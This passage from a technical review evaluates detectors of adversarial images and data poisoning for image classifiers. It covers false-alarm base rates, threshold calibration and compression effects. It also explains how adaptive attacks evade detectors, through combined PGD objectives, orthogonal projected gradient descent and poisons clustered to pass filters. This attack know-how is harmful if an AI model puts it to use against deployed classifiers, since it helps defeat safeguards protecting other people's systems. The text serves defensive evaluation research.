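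Chang and colleagues tested Diva only on attacks that corrupt labels to lower a classifier's overall accuracy. It recognised two such attacks that were absent from its training, though one of them less reliably. Clean-label poisoning leaves overall accuracy almost unchanged, so Diva has very little to measure. Its accuracy estimates were typically wrong by 10 to 12 points, whereas five Bullseye poisons in Aghakhani and colleagues' tests changed accuracy on clean pictures by a fraction of a point.

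A defender can also check inputs for backdoor triggers when the model is in use, instead of searching the training data. *Kill Two Birds with One Stone!* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) presents UniGuard, which checks incoming inputs for both adversarial examples and backdoor triggers. Like Karkar and colleagues' detector, it looks for inputs that take an unusual path through the network's layers. UniGuard reduces each layer's activations to a short list of numbers and treats the lists as successive points in a signal. A recurrent network, a type designed for sequences, compresses the signal, and a Fourier transform converts the result into frequencies. An anomaly detector fitted only to clean inputs then classifies the input as normal or anomalous.

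With the false-positive rate set to 1%, UniGuard caught 98.7% to 99.4% of the images carrying triggers in five backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10. On the same backdoored networks, it caught at least 96% of adversarial examples from each of seven attacks. Without the recurrent network, its detection rate for one of the backdoors fell from 99% to 1.8%. Fu and colleagues also trained a backdoor to imitate the course of clean inputs through the network. UniGuard still caught 89.4% of those triggers, but with a false-positive rate of 8.3%.

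UniGuard would not stop Bullseye Polytope in SimCat's test. The encoder is frozen, so the poisons change only the final linear classifier. Because the target photograph is also unaltered, every earlier layer responds to it exactly as it would in a clean system. To prevent the misclassification, the defender has to find the poisons before training the classifier.

### Poisons designed to pass a filter

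Attackers can also design poisons to evade the filter. According to Saha and colleagues, *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, by Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), does this by placing poisons close together so that they don't appear as isolated points. For example, a nearest-neighbour filter with k = 20 would pass all 25 poisons in a tight group, because each poison's 20 nearest neighbours would share its label.

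Extra poisons can also shift the class average that a filter uses to detect them. If half the pictures in a class are poisons in a tight group, the average lies midway between that group and the centre of the clean pictures, so distance from the average no longer distinguishes the two groups. Something like this seems to have happened when Aghakhani and colleagues used 25 Bullseye poisons in a class of 50. Removing the 40% of pictures farthest from their class averages lowered the attack's success only from 75% to 70%, although they had not designed the poisons to evade the filter.

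SimCat's filter does not use a class average, so extra poisons cannot shift its boundary after training. But the boundary depends on the examples the defender has collected, and an attacker who knows it could add a term to the poisoning objective that keeps every poison on the clean side. Moayeri and Feizi did not test such poisons.

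## How many alarms would be false in use?

SimCat reaches 79.2% accuracy on ImageNet with 100 examples of each attack, in a test where half the pictures were attacks. A working service would probably receive a much smaller share. If one picture in a thousand were an attack, about 99.6% of SimCat's alarms would be false.

### From balanced tests to rare attacks

Suppose SimCat is equally accurate on clean and attacked pictures, so that its true-positive rate is 79.2% and its false-positive rate is 20.8%. A million pictures with 1,000 attacks among them would then produce

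- 1,000 × 0.792 = 792 real alarms
- 999,000 × 0.208 = 207,792 false alarms

Only 792 of the 208,584 alarms are real, or 0.38%, so someone would have to check about 263 alarms to find one attack. SimCat's accuracy on these pictures is still 79.2%, but a detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.9% accurate.

The general formula is Bayes' theorem. With π for the share of inputs that are attacks, and TPR and FPR for the true- and false-positive rates,

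share of alarms that are real = π · TPR / ( π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR )

An alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate. For SimCat this factor is 3.8, so odds of 1 to 999 become about 1 to 262. The table shows the share of alarms that are real at three false-positive rates, with the true-positive rate fixed at 79.2%.

| False-positive rate | Half are attacks | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
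|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20.8% | 79.2% | 3.7% | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| 1% | 98.8% | 44.4% | 7.3% | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 88.9% | 44.2% | 7.3% |

If one picture in a thousand is an attack, more than nine in ten alarms are false even with a false-positive rate of 1%. Catching every attack would raise the share of alarms that are correct only from 7.3% to 9.1%.

The top row depends on the assumption of equal error rates, because Moayeri and Feizi give only the accuracy. A detector with 79.2% accuracy could also raise no false alarms and catch 58.4% of attacks, or catch every attack and flag 41.6% of clean pictures.

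*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes the same argument about detecting break-ins to computer systems. In its example, a small network logs a million records a day, and 20 of them come from break-ins. If the detector catches every break-in and has a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms are real, but at a rate of 1 in 1,000 only about 2% are. Axelsson cites studies of power stations and factories which suggest that most operators have lost faith in an alarm by the time half its warnings are false.

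Common performance measures hide this mistake. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) give the example of a detector with a true-positive rate of 99% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It looks excellent on a standard performance curve, but with one attack per hundred clean inputs, it raises 100 false alarms for every 99 attacks it detects. They also reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found that more than half used measures at least partly unsuited to the application.

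How much false alarms matter depends on what happens to the flagged pictures. Checking 10,000 a day by hand is far too much for a small team, but that many may be acceptable if the system only passes them to a slower or hardened classifier.

### Setting the threshold from clean pictures

SimCat raises an alarm when it estimates the probability of an attack to be above one half. That threshold suits its training set, in which half the pictures are attacks. In use, a defender can choose a higher threshold using only clean pictures.

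*A Few Large Shifts* gives a rule for this. Run the finished detector on n clean pictures that played no part in its training, and sort their scores from lowest to highest. For a desired false-positive rate α, the threshold is the score in position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 clean pictures and α = 5%, k is 95. A new clean picture is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and it sets off an alarm only in the top five, so the chance is 5%. For α = 1%, the threshold is the highest of the 99 scores. With fewer than 99 pictures, k exceeds n, and the rule sets an infinite threshold, so the detector never raises an alarm.

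This guarantee is an average over all the sets of clean pictures the defender might have collected, so a particular set may give a threshold that is too low. If the true false-positive rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarm in n clean pictures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so a defender who sees no false alarm can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. The same bound holds if the defender sets the threshold at the highest of n clean scores. With 99 pictures, the defender can therefore be confident only that the rate is below 3%. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 pictures, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

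Most defenders can easily collect this many clean pictures, so they can control false alarms even with few attack examples. But having few attack examples makes it hard to know how many attacks the detector catches. If it flags all of five attacked pictures kept out of training, it could still miss up to 45% of such attacks.

Raising the threshold also makes the detector miss more attacks. Suppose SimCat's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for clean pictures and one for attacked ones, and a threshold halfway between them gives 79.2% accuracy. The AUC would then be about 87%. If the threshold were raised until only 1% of clean pictures set off the alarm, SimCat would catch about 24% of attacks. If one picture in a thousand were attacked, 2.4% of alarms would be real. SimCat's actual scores may not follow bell curves, but achieving the figures in the 1% row of the table above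 clearly requires a much better detector, not just a different threshold.

*A Few Large Shifts* set its threshold on 5,000 clean pictures and checked it on another 5,000. The target false-alarm rate was 5%, and the measured rate was 5.58%, with a 95% interval of 4.98% to 6.25%. Chance variation in the two samples could easily account for the difference. Arp and colleagues warn against using the test data for both steps, because this makes a detector look better than it is.

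### How certain is a few-shot result?

A few-shot result depends partly on chance, because five other training examples would have produced a different detector, and the same detector would have scored differently on other test pictures.

The second kind of uncertainty is easy to calculate. Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues report how many attacks their detector catches at a false-positive rate of 1%, using 200 clean test pictures for each attack. One per cent of 200 is two pictures. For an observed rate p in n pictures, the Wilson interval, a standard choice for small rates, is

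[ p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / ( 1 + z²/n )

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.01 and n = 200, this gives 1.9% ± 1.6 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 3.6%. At that threshold the detector caught 90.5% of PGD attacks. If one picture in a thousand were an attack, between 2.5% and 25% of its alarms would be real, which is too wide a range for planning how many people should check them.

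The choice of training examples matters most when there are only a few. Moayeri and Feizi's results are averaged over ten trials, so they don't show this effect. An average of 68.5% could come from ten detectors that all score about 68.5%, or from eight that score 73% and two that score 50.5%, which is no better than guessing. In the second case, a defender with one set of five examples per attack would have a one-in-five chance of getting a useless detector and might not be able to tell.

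The average is also uncertain. If the accuracies of single trials had a standard deviation of five points, the average of ten trials would have a standard error of about 1.6 points. More trials would reduce the standard error but not remove errors that all the trials share, such as those caused by anything unusual in the 200 photographs used for the Carlini-Wagner attack.

Liu and colleagues averaged PAD's results over 1,000 tasks, each with newly drawn examples. This makes the average much more precise, but they too don't report how much the results varied between tasks. A defender has only one set of examples, so the score that PAD exceeds on nine tasks out of ten would be more useful than the average.

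### A detector that expects half its inputs to be attacks

PAD's full method cannot use a threshold set in this way, because it assigns exactly half of each batch's total weight to the "attacked" class. Liu and colleagues justify this by treating an attack and normal conditions as equally likely. If one picture in a thousand were an attack, 97% of batches of 30 pictures would contain no attacks, and PAD would still flag roughly 15 pictures in each. Its false-positive rate would be close to 50%, and at most about 0.2% of its alarms would be real.

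Veilleux and colleagues found that the same balancing method lost 18 to 20 points in object recognition when they drew the shares of five classes at random. This probably understates the problem, because random shares are usually far more even than one in a thousand. Methods that judged each picture separately were unaffected, and they outperformed some methods that used the whole batch.

If PAD assumed the expected share of attacks instead of half, it would still not work on small batches. One attack in a thousand is 0.03 attacks in a batch of 30, so PAD could assign at most 3% of any picture's weight to the attacked class and would never raise an alarm. Batches would need to contain thousands of pictures, and the assumed share would again be wrong during a large attack. It seems better to judge each picture separately and set a threshold using clean pictures, although judging pictures separately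 lowered F1 by 1.5 to 7.5 points in Liu and colleagues' tests.

### Compressed and noisy pictures

A threshold set on clean pictures works only if later pictures resemble them. Online photographs have often been compressed, resized or taken with a poor camera, all of which leave small changes unrelated to their content, as attacks do.

Kim, Kim and Woo (2026), in *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, found that ordinary JPEG compression can set off a detector almost every time. Their first detector, designed to protect classifiers that distinguish real photographs from deepfakes, looked for unstable responses across several of these classifiers. The table shows how often it wrongly reported an attack. The JPEG quality values in it are estimates from visible block patterns, because the organisers of the competition that supplied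 the pictures had not released the pictures' compression history.

| Estimated JPEG quality | Pictures | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| below 50 | 556 | 87.2% |
| 50–59 | 618 | 71.7% |
| 60–69 | 469 | 43.1% |
| 70–79 | 823 | 23.0% |
| 80–89 | 1,091 | 10.5% |
| 90 and above | 2,445 | 6.7% |

The rate across all 6,002 pictures is about 27%. Even the best group's rate, 6.7%, is too high for a service that is rarely attacked.

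Their second detector measured how far a picture's embedding lay from each class average, adjusted for the normal spread in each direction. This made the confusion worse. With one of the two classifiers, heavily compressed real photographs scored as more suspicious than adversarial pictures in about 98% of pairs. Combining the distances from five layers appeared to solve the problem, with an AUC of 100% on a pilot set of 100 pictures per category. On the full set of 24,404 pictures, the detector caught none of the 1,002 adversarial pictures. Kim and colleagues had recomputed the averages and spreads on the larger, more varied set, which made the typical distance almost seven times as large, but had kept the pilot's decision rule.

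Results for random noise are more encouraging. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) tested its detector on pictures with harmless Gaussian noise and reports 96.43% accuracy, an AUC of 0.99, 97% precision and a 96% true-positive rate. If half the test pictures were attacks, the false-positive rate was about 3%. The benchmark also includes JPEG compression, blur and pixelation, but these figures cover only Gaussian noise, and a detector that rarely flags noisy pictures may still flag compressed ones.

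*A Few Large Shifts* found that a threshold set on ordinary pictures can raise too many false alarms on pictures that have been severely but harmlessly altered. Resetting the threshold on clean pictures with the same changes brought the false alarm rate back to between 4.50% and 5.36% for five kinds of change, against a target of 5%. This works if the defender knows which changes to expect. When compressed and uncompressed pictures arrive together, a single threshold high enough for the compressed ones will miss more attacks on the uncompressed ones, so separate thresholds for different levels of quality may work better.

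There is less evidence about resizing. *A Few Large Shifts* measured how random crops, flips and noise affect a classifier's layers, and found an unusually large jump between layers in 3.6% of cases, compared with 87.5% for attacks. But it set the limit for "unusually large" using harmless transformations, and it compared each picture with its original, which a detector does not have.

SimCat may well be sensitive to changes such as noise and compression. Chen and colleagues showed that the layer SimCat uses retains nearly all the information about random noise, and one of SimCat's eight training attacks alters JPEG coefficients. Moayeri and Feizi's main tests compare attacked pictures only with clean ones, so a detector that had partly learned to recognise noise or compression would still have scored well. Adding compressed, resized and noisy clean pictures to the training set would be an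 easy precaution.

### Which recent papers report low false-positive rates?

Published results give true-positive rates at a false-positive rate of 1% for two of the recent detectors. UniGuard caught at least 96% of adversarial examples from each of seven attacks. The detector by Ben Hmida and colleagues caught 89% to 99% of image attacks of the kind it had trained on. When it was trained on white-box attacks and tested on black-box ones, or the reverse, it caught 93.3% to 100%. This last test seems to have used only 30 clean pictures per attack, so even zero false alarms would show only that the false-positive rate is below about 10%.

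For attackers who know the detector, *A Few Large Shifts* gives its main results at false-positive rates of 5% and above. If one picture in a thousand were an attack, only 2% of alarms would be correct at a 5% false-positive rate, even if the detector caught every attack.

Li and Shoukry report precision and true-positive rates for KoALA, but precision depends on the share of pictures that are attacks. If half their test pictures were attacks, then at one attack per thousand pictures, precision would fall from 96% to about 2.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 71% to about 0.2% on Tiny-ImageNet. KoALA raises an alarm when two predicted classes disagree, so a defender has no single score threshold to raise to reduce false alarms.

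## What happens when the attacker knows the detector?

An attacker who knows about a detector can try to fool both it and the classifier. Some detectors that caught 98% of attacks made without knowledge of them have failed completely against attacks designed to fool both. SimCat and a few newer detectors did better in their own tests, but SimCat's test used a weak attack, and the best-tested recent detector still missed more than half of the ℓ∞ attacks on each of its three datasets.

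### Fooling two models at once

SimCat's score is a linear rule on the output of a network, so it has a gradient with respect to the pixels, just as the classifier's loss does. An attacker with a copy of both models can therefore run PGD on a combined objective:

maximise over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε: L(f(x + δ), y) + λ · L(d(x + δ), 1)

Here f is the classifier, y the correct class, d the detector, and 1 the detector's label for "attacked". The first term grows as the classifier's output moves away from the correct class, and the second grows as the detector's output moves away from "attacked". The weight λ sets how much the second term counts.

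An oblivious attack is designed only for the first goal, so any trace it leaves for a detector is a side effect of how the attack works. In MNIST's pictures of handwritten digits, for example, the pixels along the border are almost always black, and ordinary attacks brighten them slightly. Carlini and Wagner (2017) found in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* that one early detector worked well on MNIST because of this brightening. An attacker who knows this can leave the border alone. On CIFAR-10, where the pictures fill the frame, the same method found no difference between clean and attacked pictures.

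A high score against oblivious attacks therefore shows that existing attacks leave a trace. It doesn't show that an attack has to leave one.

### Ten detectors, then four more

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven research groups. Six were much less effective than their inventors had believed, even when the attacker used a strong attack without knowing about the detector. All ten failed when the attacker knew how they worked. The table shows four of the detectors. The last column gives the average ℓ2 size of the change the attacker needed, first without the detector and then with it.

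| What the detector does | Pictures | Result against a strong oblivious attack | Change needed, without → with detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| adds an "attacked" class to the classifier | MNIST | caught 98.5% | 2.05 → 2.26 |
| reads the picture with a separate network | MNIST | 98% accurate | 2.05 → 2.31 |
| measures how typical the last layer's activations are | MNIST | worked | 2.05 → 3.81 |
| reads the classifier's inner layers | CIFAR-10 | caught 81%, with 28% false positives | 0.169 → 0.227 |

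The first two detectors had looked almost perfect, but the adaptive attack succeeded every time with changes only 10% to 13% larger. The third forced the attacker to make changes that people could begin to notice, but it did not work on CIFAR-10 even against oblivious attacks. The fourth raised the necessary change by 34%, to 0.227, but that is only about one brightness level out of 255 when spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture.

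Keeping the detector secret helped little. In one test, Carlini and Wagner split the training data equally between the attacker and the defender. The attacker trained a substitute for the first detector in the table, attacked the substitute, and used the resulting pictures against the real detector. The attack succeeded 98% of the time, as it had without a detector, and the average change rose only from 5.1 to 5.3.

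Four years later, *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) presented an attack that defeated four newer detectors from leading conferences. In every case, it reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% and the detector's AUC to below 50%, which means the detector tended to score attacked pictures as less suspicious than clean ones. In the original evaluation of one of these detectors, adaptive attacks had a reported success rate of 2%. With the same limit on how much a picture could be changed, the new attack succeeded 100% of the time at a false-positive rate of 5%, and 93% of the time even when the detector rejected half of all clean pictures.

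### How an adaptive attack can fail by accident

The detector was the same in both cases, so the gap between 2% and 100% came from the attack. Bryniarski and colleagues blame the usual practice of adding the attacker's two goals, fooling the classifier and evading the detector, together with a fixed weight λ. Such an attack can use most of its perturbation budget on one goal and run out before it reaches the other, a problem they call perturbation waste.

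Suppose an attacker can change a picture in two independent directions, by a total length of at most 2. Each unit in the first direction lowers the detector's score by 3, and the attacker needs to lower it from 3 to 0. Each unit in the second lowers the classifier's margin for the correct class by 1, and the attacker needs to lower it from 1 to 0. A change of (1, 1) achieves both and has a length of only 1.41. But an attack that minimises the equally weighted sum of the score and the margin moves three times as far in the first direction as in the second, and reaches the length limit at about (1.90, 0.63). The detector's score is then −2.7, far lower than necessary, but the margin is still 0.37, so the classifier still picks the correct class.

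A different λ would fix this example, but the right value varies from picture to picture and can change during the search. Bryniarski and colleagues instead pursue one goal at a time. They change the picture until the classifier assigns it to the wrong class, then change it to evade the detector, switching back if the classifier no longer makes the mistake. Their stronger version also removes the part of each step that would undo progress on the other goal.

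If a detector withstands an attack that uses a single fixed weight, the detector may be robust, or the attacker may have chosen a poor weight.

### How SimCat trains against its own evasions

Moayeri and Feizi trained SimCat on 25 examples of each of the eight ImageNet attacks. They then attacked it with PGD on the combined objective, giving the two goals equal weight and limiting the perturbation to an ℓ2 norm of 2.0. SimCat still detected 39.25% of the images altered by this adaptive attack.

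They then hardened the detector by adversarial training. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024), which applies adversarial training to detectors more generally, describes it as a game in which the attacker changes the image to raise the detector's loss and the defender changes the detector's parameters to lower it. For SimCat, the steps are:

1. Fit the usual linear rule to the clean pictures and their attacked versions.
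2. Make a second copy of each clean picture by cropping it at random and sometimes flipping it.
3. Alter every attacked picture so that it evades the current detector and still fools the classifier.
4. Refit the linear rule to everything: the clean pictures, their copies, the original attacked pictures and the new evasive ones.
5. Combine the old weights ω with the newly fitted weights ω′ to get (ω + βω′) / (1 + β), and return to step 3.

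The copies in step 2 keep the numbers of clean and attacked pictures equal. Ordinary adversarial training changes the model only slightly between attacks, but SimCat can solve for the best rule each time because the encoder is fixed and the problem is convex. Twenty rounds took about 15 minutes.

| Version of SimCat | Accuracy without evasion (%) | Attacked pictures still detected under evasion (%) |
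|---|---|---|
| original | 73.21 | 39.25 |
| with altered copies of all training pictures | 74.87 | 37.40 |
| with adversarial training | 74.23 | 67.95 |
| with adversarial training and copies of clean pictures | 73.55 | 71.70 |

Adversarial training accounts for the improvement, since altered copies alone did not help. Moayeri and Feizi add that it also raised ordinary accuracy, but only by 0.34 points. The original SimCat had an accuracy of 74.3% in their main experiment, which used the same number of examples, so two runs of the same detector differed by more than this increase.

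Each round adds only the latest evasive pictures, so a newly fitted rule can become worse at catching earlier ones. Step 5 should prevent this by keeping part of the old weights. Moayeri and Feizi report that when each new rule completely replaced the old one, the detector became less robust than the original. But they list β as 100, which makes the mixture 99% new weights and 1% old. It is hard to see how 1% could make such a difference. Either the detector is extremely sensitive to its weights, or there is an error in the listed value or the formula.

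### How strong was the attack on SimCat?

The first problem is that the caption to Moayeri and Feizi's results contradicts their text about what the 71.70% measures. The caption defines robustness as the percentage of attacked pictures that the adaptive attack can get past the detector, which would mean that adversarial training made SimCat much worse. The text treats higher figures as better and describes the original result as a loss of 34 points in detection, so the figures must be the percentage still detected.

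The attack may also have been unable to use its whole budget. Moayeri and Feizi list 20 steps of size 0.05. If these are absolute lengths, the steps can add up to at most 20 × 0.05 = 1.0, half the permitted 2.0, and only if they all point the same way. Some software defines the step size as a fraction of the budget, and in that case the attack could have reached the limit. Moayeri and Feizi explain that they kept the steps small and few so that the evasive pictures would retain the character of the original attacks. This makes sense for training, but in a test it can make the detector look more robust than it is.

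Even the full budget, an ℓ2 length of 2.0, was small. An ImageNet picture of the usual size has 150,528 values. If these run from 0 to 1, a length of 2.0 spread evenly changes each by about 1.3 brightness levels out of 255, and a length of 1.0 changes each by less than one level. The ordinary ℓ2 attack in SimCat's training set had a budget of about 9.4 on the same scale. The original detector caught only 39% even though the additional change was so small, which suggests that SimCat is fragile without adversarial training.

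The attack also started from pictures that were already adversarial and carried the traces SimCat had learned to recognise, so it had to remove or hide those traces within the small extra budget. A real attacker could start with a clean photograph and avoid leaving the traces at all. Starting from an adversarial picture isn't always a weakness. Carlini and Wagner did the same against one of their ten detectors, but they set no fixed limit on the change and let the search continue until the picture passed.

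The published figures also imply that the hardened detector raises many false alarms. On a test with equal numbers of clean and attacked pictures, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate equals twice the accuracy minus 100%, which for this detector is 2 × 73.55% − 100% = 47.1%. It seems safe to assume that the detector catches at least 71.7% of attacked pictures when nobody tries to evade it. If so, it must also flag at least 24.6% of clean ones. A detector can always appear more robust by flagging more pictures, and one that flagged everything would detect 100% of evasive pictures. Comparing the original and hardened detectors at the same false-positive rate would show how much of the improvement is real.

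Moayeri and Feizi tried only ℓ2 changes and used the same kind of attack for training and testing, so their results don't show whether the hardened detector would withstand an evasive ℓ∞, colour or compression attack. They also weighted the two goals equally, so their attack could waste effort, as Bryniarski and colleagues describe, on making the classifier more wrong after it has already been fooled.

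### Detecting an attack after receiving examples of it

MetaAdvDet and PAD, the two meta-learned detectors, are tested against white-box attacks after the defender has updated the detector on labelled examples of the evasive attack. Their results look much better than those of the ten early detectors, but the tests measure different things.

Both tests use a device from Carlini and Wagner, which merges the classifier and the detector into a single network. If the classifier has N classes, the merged network has one more output,

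Z(N + 1) = 2 · p · (largest class logit)

where p is the detector's probability that the picture is attacked. Suppose the largest class logit is 6. With p = 0.7 the extra output is 8.4, so the merged network answers "attacked". With p = 0.4 it is 4.8, so the network gives the classifier's answer. An ordinary targeted attack on the merged network that reaches a wrong class has therefore fooled both models.

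Ma and colleagues made such attacks against MetaAdvDet's master network, before it was adjusted to the new attack. They then updated a copy of the network on one or five labelled examples of each kind and tested the copy, so the attacker had not studied the network that judged the pictures. The F1 scores on CIFAR-10 were still only 54.8% with one example and 60.7% with five for the Carlini-Wagner attack, and 55.3% and 63.3% for a repeated version of the fast gradient sign method. All four are below the 66.7% that a detector would score by accepting every picture. On MNIST the scores were between 92.0% and 99.4%, but the 2017 study found that MNIST is a poor guide to other pictures.

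Liu and colleagues strengthened the attack by targeting the detector after it had been adjusted for each task. They kept only the images that fooled both the classifier and this detector, then gave the detector labelled examples of these. The table compares the resulting F1 scores (%) with those on unseen oblivious attacks.

| | Oblivious, 1-shot | 5-shot | Evasive, 1-shot | 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
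| **CIFAR-10:** MetaAdvDet | 60.5 | 72.2 | 60.9 | 69.9 |
| PAD | 85.3 | 88.9 | 90.3 | 91.5 |
| **ImageNette:** MetaAdvDet | 57.2 | 76.8 | 57.4 | 70.9 |
| PAD | 79.1 | 88.4 | 78.1 | 88.5 |

On CIFAR-10, PAD did better against the attack designed to evade it than against attacks made without regard to it. Before the update, the detector missed every evasive image by construction, so the results show how well it recovers, not how well it resists evasion. The evasive images also came from a Carlini-Wagner attack, one of the nine attacks in PAD's training set, whereas the others came from attacks it had never seen.

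Quick recovery is useful if the defender can notice and label a few of the pictures that got through, but an attacker who learns of the update can attack the new detector in the same way. To measure resistance, the researchers would have had to attack the updated detector and score it without giving it any more examples.

### A verifier trained against evasion

A more demanding test appeared in November 2026. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, leave the classifier unchanged and train a second network, the verifier, to check its answers. The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier and also predicts a class. The system raises an alarm if the verifier gives too little probability to the class that the classifier chose:

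A(x) = 1 − (verifier's probability for the classifier's answer)

If the classifier labels an attacked picture of a frog "ship" and the verifier gives "ship" a probability of 10%, the score is 0.9. Each class has its own threshold, set so that about 5% of clean pictures cause an alarm.

During training, the system makes difficult examples with seven steps of PGD and an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. For a picture x with correct class y, it picks a wrong class r and looks for the altered picture u that minimises

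CE(f(u), r) − CE(g(u), y) + 0.05 · G(u, r)

where CE is the cross-entropy loss, f the classifier and g the verifier. The first term pushes the classifier towards the wrong class, and the second pushes the verifier away from the right one. The third, G, is small when the classifier's inner activations resemble those of genuine pictures of class r. To compute it, the system compares up to 256 activations with their typical values for that class, which Vashagh and Razavi-Far call the class's activation signature. The verifier then learns to give u its correct label. It also trains on clean pictures, and a further term keeps its answers on them close to the classifier's.

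The verifier is therefore close to an adversarially trained classifier used as a detector, which is consistent with a proof that links robust detection to robust classification. As is usual with adversarial training, it is less accurate on clean pictures. On CIFAR-10 it classified 85.7% of them correctly, compared with 93.0% for the original classifier. The method is also not few-shot, because the verifier trains on half of each dataset's training pictures, or 25,000 for CIFAR-10.

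For each test, Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked both networks to make 1,000 pictures that were misclassified as a chosen class. They averaged the results over three versions of the system, trained from different random seeds. APGD stands for Auto-PGD, and the refined AutoAttack uses PGD to improve AutoAttack's pictures. The table gives the bypass rate in per cent, with the AUC in brackets.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
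|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 57.2 (79.1) | 56.9 (80.8) | 51.3 (79.9) |
| APGD, ℓ∞ | 57.5 (79.1) | 56.8 (80.7) | 51.2 (79.9) |
| AutoAttack with refinement, ℓ∞ | 57.1 (79.2) | 56.0 (81.2) | 51.3 (79.9) |
| Carlini-Wagner, ℓ2 | 95.6 (64.5) | 94.5 (71.5) | 37.6 (87.9) |

The verifier caught 43% of evasive ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, far more than four simpler detectors that Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked in the same way, each through its own score. Those detectors used the classifier's confidence, its overall pattern of logits, the distance of its features from class averages, or a logistic rule on its activations, and between 97% and 100% of the attacks got past them. The verifier did better because it was trained on evasive images. Without that training, its AUC against PGD on CIFAR-10 fell from 81.7% to 1.0%, and the bypass rate rose from 53.8% to 99.8%.

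The activation signatures did not help detection. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far left them out, the bypass rate for PGD on CIFAR-10 dropped from 57.2% to 51.1%, and the AUC rose from 79.1% to 83.2%. The signatures did improve the verifier's accuracy on clean images.

The three ℓ∞ results are almost identical, which is good evidence that the searches found most of what this kind of search can find. But we can learn little from them about new attacks, because APGD is a variant of the attack used in training and the refined AutoAttack ends with 80 steps of PGD.

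The bypass rates may also understate what an attacker could do. Every attack had to reach one particular wrong class, which is harder than reaching any wrong class. An attacker with copies of both networks can check a picture before sending it and try another class if it fails. If attempts at three classes each had a 57% chance of passing and were independent, at least one would pass 92% of the time. The attempts probably aren't independent, because some pictures are harder to attack than others, but the rate would still rise above 57%.

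The verifier failed against the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, flagging 4.4% of attacked pictures and 5.5% of clean ones. Its AUC of 64.5% looks better because it averages over all thresholds, including those that would reject a large share of clean pictures.

### Was the ℓ2 attack too large?

The Carlini-Wagner attack was allowed an ℓ2 length of up to 3.0. On CIFAR-10-sized images, an ℓ∞ attack that changes every pixel value by the maximum allowed has an ℓ2 length of only 1.74. Liu and colleagues used budgets of about 0.5, a sixth as large as 3.0, in their own ℓ2 tests on CIFAR-10. The high bypass rate could therefore be partly due to the larger change rather than the different distance measure.

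Image size may also explain why the STL-10 results are so different. The original STL-10 images are 96 by 96 pixels and have nine times as many values as those in CIFAR-10 or SVHN, so a perturbation of the same total length changes each value less on average.

| | CIFAR-10 and SVHN | STL-10 at full size |
|---|---|---|
| Values per picture | 3,072 | 27,648 |
| Length of a full ℓ∞ attack (8/255) | 1.74 | 5.22 |
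| Change per value if an ℓ2 length of 3.0 is spread evenly | 13.8 levels | 4.6 levels |
| Carlini-Wagner bypass rate | 94.5–95.6% | 37.6% |

On the small pictures, the ℓ2 limit is well above the size of the ℓ∞ attacks used in training, and on STL-10 it is well below. The bypass rates follow the same pattern. This explanation assumes that the verifier received STL-10 pictures at full size, which is plausible because each one took about four times as long to process. It also assumes that the attacks used much of the change they were allowed. A Carlini-Wagner attack tries to keep the change small, so its pictures may have been well inside the limit, which would make the failure on CIFAR-10 more serious. Reporting the average size of the changes, or the bypass rates at limits of 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0, would settle this.

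### What a convincing test has to include

The attack must target the final detector, after any fine-tuning, and use that detector's own score. It also has to be strong enough that its failure is evidence of a robust detector. One way to check this is to gradually raise the limit on how much the attacker can change a picture. With no limit, the attacker could replace a frog with an ordinary photograph of a ship, so the success rate must eventually approach 100%. If it levels off below that, the attack's search is failing, and its failures at smaller limits may not be due to the detector.

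The test should also include more than one way of balancing the two goals. GraphRectify, the transferable detector that Vashagh and Razavi-Far presented a month before *Learning to Verify*, had an average AUC of 87.7% under attacks aimed at both the classifier and the detector. That was higher than the verifier's AUC against ℓ∞ attacks, although GraphRectify's training included no evasive pictures. The verifier's AUC fell to 1% without such training, so GraphRectify's high score seems more likely to come from a weak attack than from a robust detector. The attacks gave both goals a fixed weight of 1 and left the classifier right on only 9% of pictures, so they may have used perturbation budget on the classifier that they needed for the detector. A natural check would be an attack that works on one goal at a time, as in Bryniarski and colleagues' study.

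The attack should start from clean pictures and measure the total change from them. It should cover at least ℓ∞ and ℓ2 changes, at budgets comparable for the picture's size, and preferably a recolouring or distortion as well. The results should give the bypass rate among pictures that fool the classifier, at a stated false-positive rate low enough for practical use. An AUC or an accuracy at an unstated false-positive rate is not enough, as with the verifier's 64.5% and SimCat's 71.70%.

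Researchers should attack many few-shot detectors fitted to different sets of examples and report the worst results as well as the average. They should also test an attacker who does not have the detector. SimCat's encoder is public, and the only secret is its linear rule, a list of 2,049 numbers. An attacker could download the encoder, generate a few attacked pictures, fit a similar rule and make new pictures that evade it. Moayeri and Feizi tested only an attacker with full knowledge, so it is unknown how often these pictures would also evade the defender's rule.

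## Does theory limit how robust a detector can be?

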